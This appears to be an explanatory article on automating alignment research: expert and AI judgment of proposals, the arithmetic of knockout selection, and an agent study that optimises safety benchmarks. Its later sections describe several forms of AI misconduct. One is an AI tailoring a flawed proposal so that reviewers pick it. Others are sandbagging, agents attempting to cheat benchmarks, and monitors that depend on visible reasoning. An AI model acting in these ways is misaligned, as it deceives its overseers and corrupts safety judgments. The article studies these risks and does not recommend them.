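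This calculation fails when researchers share the same mistakes. If the whole field overrates a fashionable method, researchers will agree on proposals that use it and all be wrong. In the extreme case, ten people with the same bias would always agree, whether they were right or wrong. The ten researchers came from one fellowship and one research centre, and Baig and colleagues say the researchers' views may not be representative.

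The filters also make 77% a poor guide to everyday choices. A research manager has to choose among all the proposals, including the many that experts are unsure about. The manager could follow Christiano's rule of rejecting whatever they can't judge, but that would rule out most of the proposals in this sample.

### AI models as judges

Because AI systems will produce far more proposals than people can read, developers would like AI to judge the proposals too. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which agreed with the researchers on 41% to 60% of the 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed most often.

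That range is about what one would expect if no model had any relevant ability. On 92 pairs, scores from random guessing have a standard deviation of about five percentage points. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average and the worst about 40%. Fable 5 may still have some relevant ability. As its reasoning effort increased, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a version of the test where it scored one proposal at a time. But both results use the same pairs, which came from only 50 proposals, so they are weaker evidence than they seem.

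Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it agreed with the researchers on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised models' scores on these pairs by 17 points. This weakness matters because best-of-n usually means choosing among several answers to one question. However, a developer who wants a direct answer to the question might prefer the models' choices.

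Models that are good at other tasks don't seem to automatically have this kind of judgment. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

### A knockout among eight proposals

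Small differences in judgment add up when someone has to choose from many proposals. Suppose there are eight, one of them really is the best, and a judge compares them two at a time in a knockout tournament. The best proposal has to win three comparisons. If the judge gets each of these right with an independent probability of 77%, the best proposal wins the tournament with probability 0.77³, or 46%. The same calculation for other probabilities, and for a much larger tournament of ten rounds, gives:

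| Chance of judging each comparison correctly | Best of 8 wins | Best of 1,024 wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin toss) | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 53% | 15% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 22% | 0.6% |
| 77% | 46% | 7% |
| 87% | 66% | 25% |

Narrowing a million proposals to one takes 20 rounds of pairwise comparisons, and each comparison would have to be right about 97% of the time for the best proposal to have an even chance of being chosen. AI's ability to produce ideas in huge numbers, the second step of Leike's argument, therefore helps less than it seems to unless judgment also improves.

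Losing the best proposal may not be serious in ordinary research, because the second-best idea may be nearly as good. The winner will also usually be better than average. The loss is serious if only one of the eight proposals is sound and the other seven have a flaw that would make an AI system dangerous. A judge who is right 77% of the time would then choose a dangerous proposal more often than the sound one.

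The calculation assumes that every comparison is equally hard, but proposals in the later rounds would probably be closer in quality and harder to tell apart. It also assumes that errors are independent. If they are, adding judges works well. A majority of three judges, each right 77% of the time, is right 87% of the time, and the best proposal then wins 65% of the tournaments. Suppose instead that 23% of the best proposals look unappealing to every judge, perhaps because they use an unfamiliar method, and that judges always recognise the other 77%. The best proposal then wins 77% of the time, which is better than 46%, but adding judges or repeating the tournament can't raise that figure.

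### Research with a score to improve

People don't have to guess which proposal is better if they can try them all and measure the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents test proposals this way for ten known failures in small models, including sycophancy, deception and revealing private information. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. All five could see one another's results.

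The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model told the truth in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half of the gap to 100%. Agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities on three standard tests.

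The agents improved the scores for all ten failures, but improvement on the benchmarks they were optimising is weak evidence, because selecting the highest of about 150 scores favours lucky methods. Chen and colleagues therefore kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark too. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose one leading method per failure for two further tests. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced almost every failure in Petri, a tool in which an AI tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. Nobody had selected methods on their Petri results, so the winner's curse does not affect those results. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

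For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues see this as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for methods and people refining what the agents find. They don't treat it as a direct contest, because the human researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas.

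Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers 20%, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. The 85% is the average of the best method from each run, while the 20% is the average of all the human proposals. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one, which would put the best human idea above 60%. The agents' lower cost is a more robust advantage. At about $4 an hour each, five agents cost less than $1,000 for 48 hours, not counting the computing used for training. One researcher at the study's rate of $150 an hour costs $1,200 for eight hours.

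Human judgment didn't help with choosing a research direction. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own. When scoring is fast and fairly reliable, choosing a bad proposal matters little because it wastes only half an hour of training.

### From measured results to a safety case

In work like this, a benchmark replaces the human selector, so Leike's third step holds without anyone recognising a good proposal by reading it. The fourth step also holds, at least for small models and familiar failures, since the selected methods passed tests that the agents hadn't seen. People still have to choose what to measure. Anthropic notes that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that the study didn't test whether the improvements last through extended further training on other tasks.

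The fifth step, using the results to align a more capable system, requires a judgment that no benchmark provides. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), point out that nobody can safely put a sufficiently advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to test something else, such as the AI's honesty in an evaluation, and then decide how much they can infer from the result about the situations that matter. That decision is conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, even if every experiment behind it was rigorous.

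Someone then has to combine many such results into an overall assessment of whether the system is safe. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of missing a serious problem. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. But if there is a 2% chance that a shared mistaken assumption makes all five miss it, the risk is at least 2,000 times as high. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors because the AIs doing the research may be copies of one model and their studies share methods and assumptions. They argue that this could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone.

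There is little evidence that people can reliably pick out good conceptual work. TASTE offers only indirect evidence about this, since its proposals were for experiments. But if experts' agreement about concrete experimental plans is mostly no better than chance, there is little reason to expect them to agree more about abstract arguments that no experiment will test. Mistakes can also be more serious in safety research. Carlsmith observes that a failed attempt to make AI more capable wastes some time and money, while a flaw in the argument for releasing a dangerous system may leave no chance to try again.

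Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first and using it to improve the evaluation of everything else. Researchers could insert subtle errors into philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. They could also keep recent results in a specialised field out of a model's training data, then test whether people from outside the field can use the model to reproduce those results. The plan is sensible because it would let researchers partly measure how well people can judge such work. However, success at finding planted errors may not carry over to arguments whose errors nobody knows.

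### If the AI wants a particular proposal to win

So far, the judges' mistakes have been unrelated to the AI's goals. Suppose instead that an AI submits eight proposals with the goal of getting people to choose one that contains a hidden flaw. It tailors that proposal to reviewers' tastes, so that a judge prefers it to each of the others 77% of the time. The flawed proposal then wins the knockout 46% of the time, compared with 12.5% in a random draw, so careful selection produces a worse outcome than choosing at random.

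Adding reviewers would make the problem worse. A majority of three independent judges with the same weakness would prefer the flawed proposal in 87% of comparisons, and that proposal would win 65% of the tournaments. Reviewers could do better by looking for flaws as well as appeal, but the AI would choose a flaw they were unlikely to find.

An AI could also hold back its best ideas, which Carlsmith calls sandbagging. Selection doesn't protect against this, because even a perfect judge can choose only from what is submitted. If all eight proposals are mediocre, the winner will be too, and the reviewers may conclude that the problem is harder than it is.

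Measurable research is safer against such an AI because a hidden benchmark would expose a method that doesn't work. But it could still miss a working method's harmful effect if nobody measures that effect. Agents in the study by Chen and colleagues sometimes tried to cheat even without such a plan. According to Anthropic, an AI monitor found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of them because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, and warns that this might not be true of future models.

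People could have a weaker model, which they may have better grounds to trust, do research on a stronger one. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This result is encouraging for research that can be scored. If the weaker model had instead argued that the stronger one was safe, people would still have had to judge the argument and rely on their trust in the weaker model for whatever they couldn't check.
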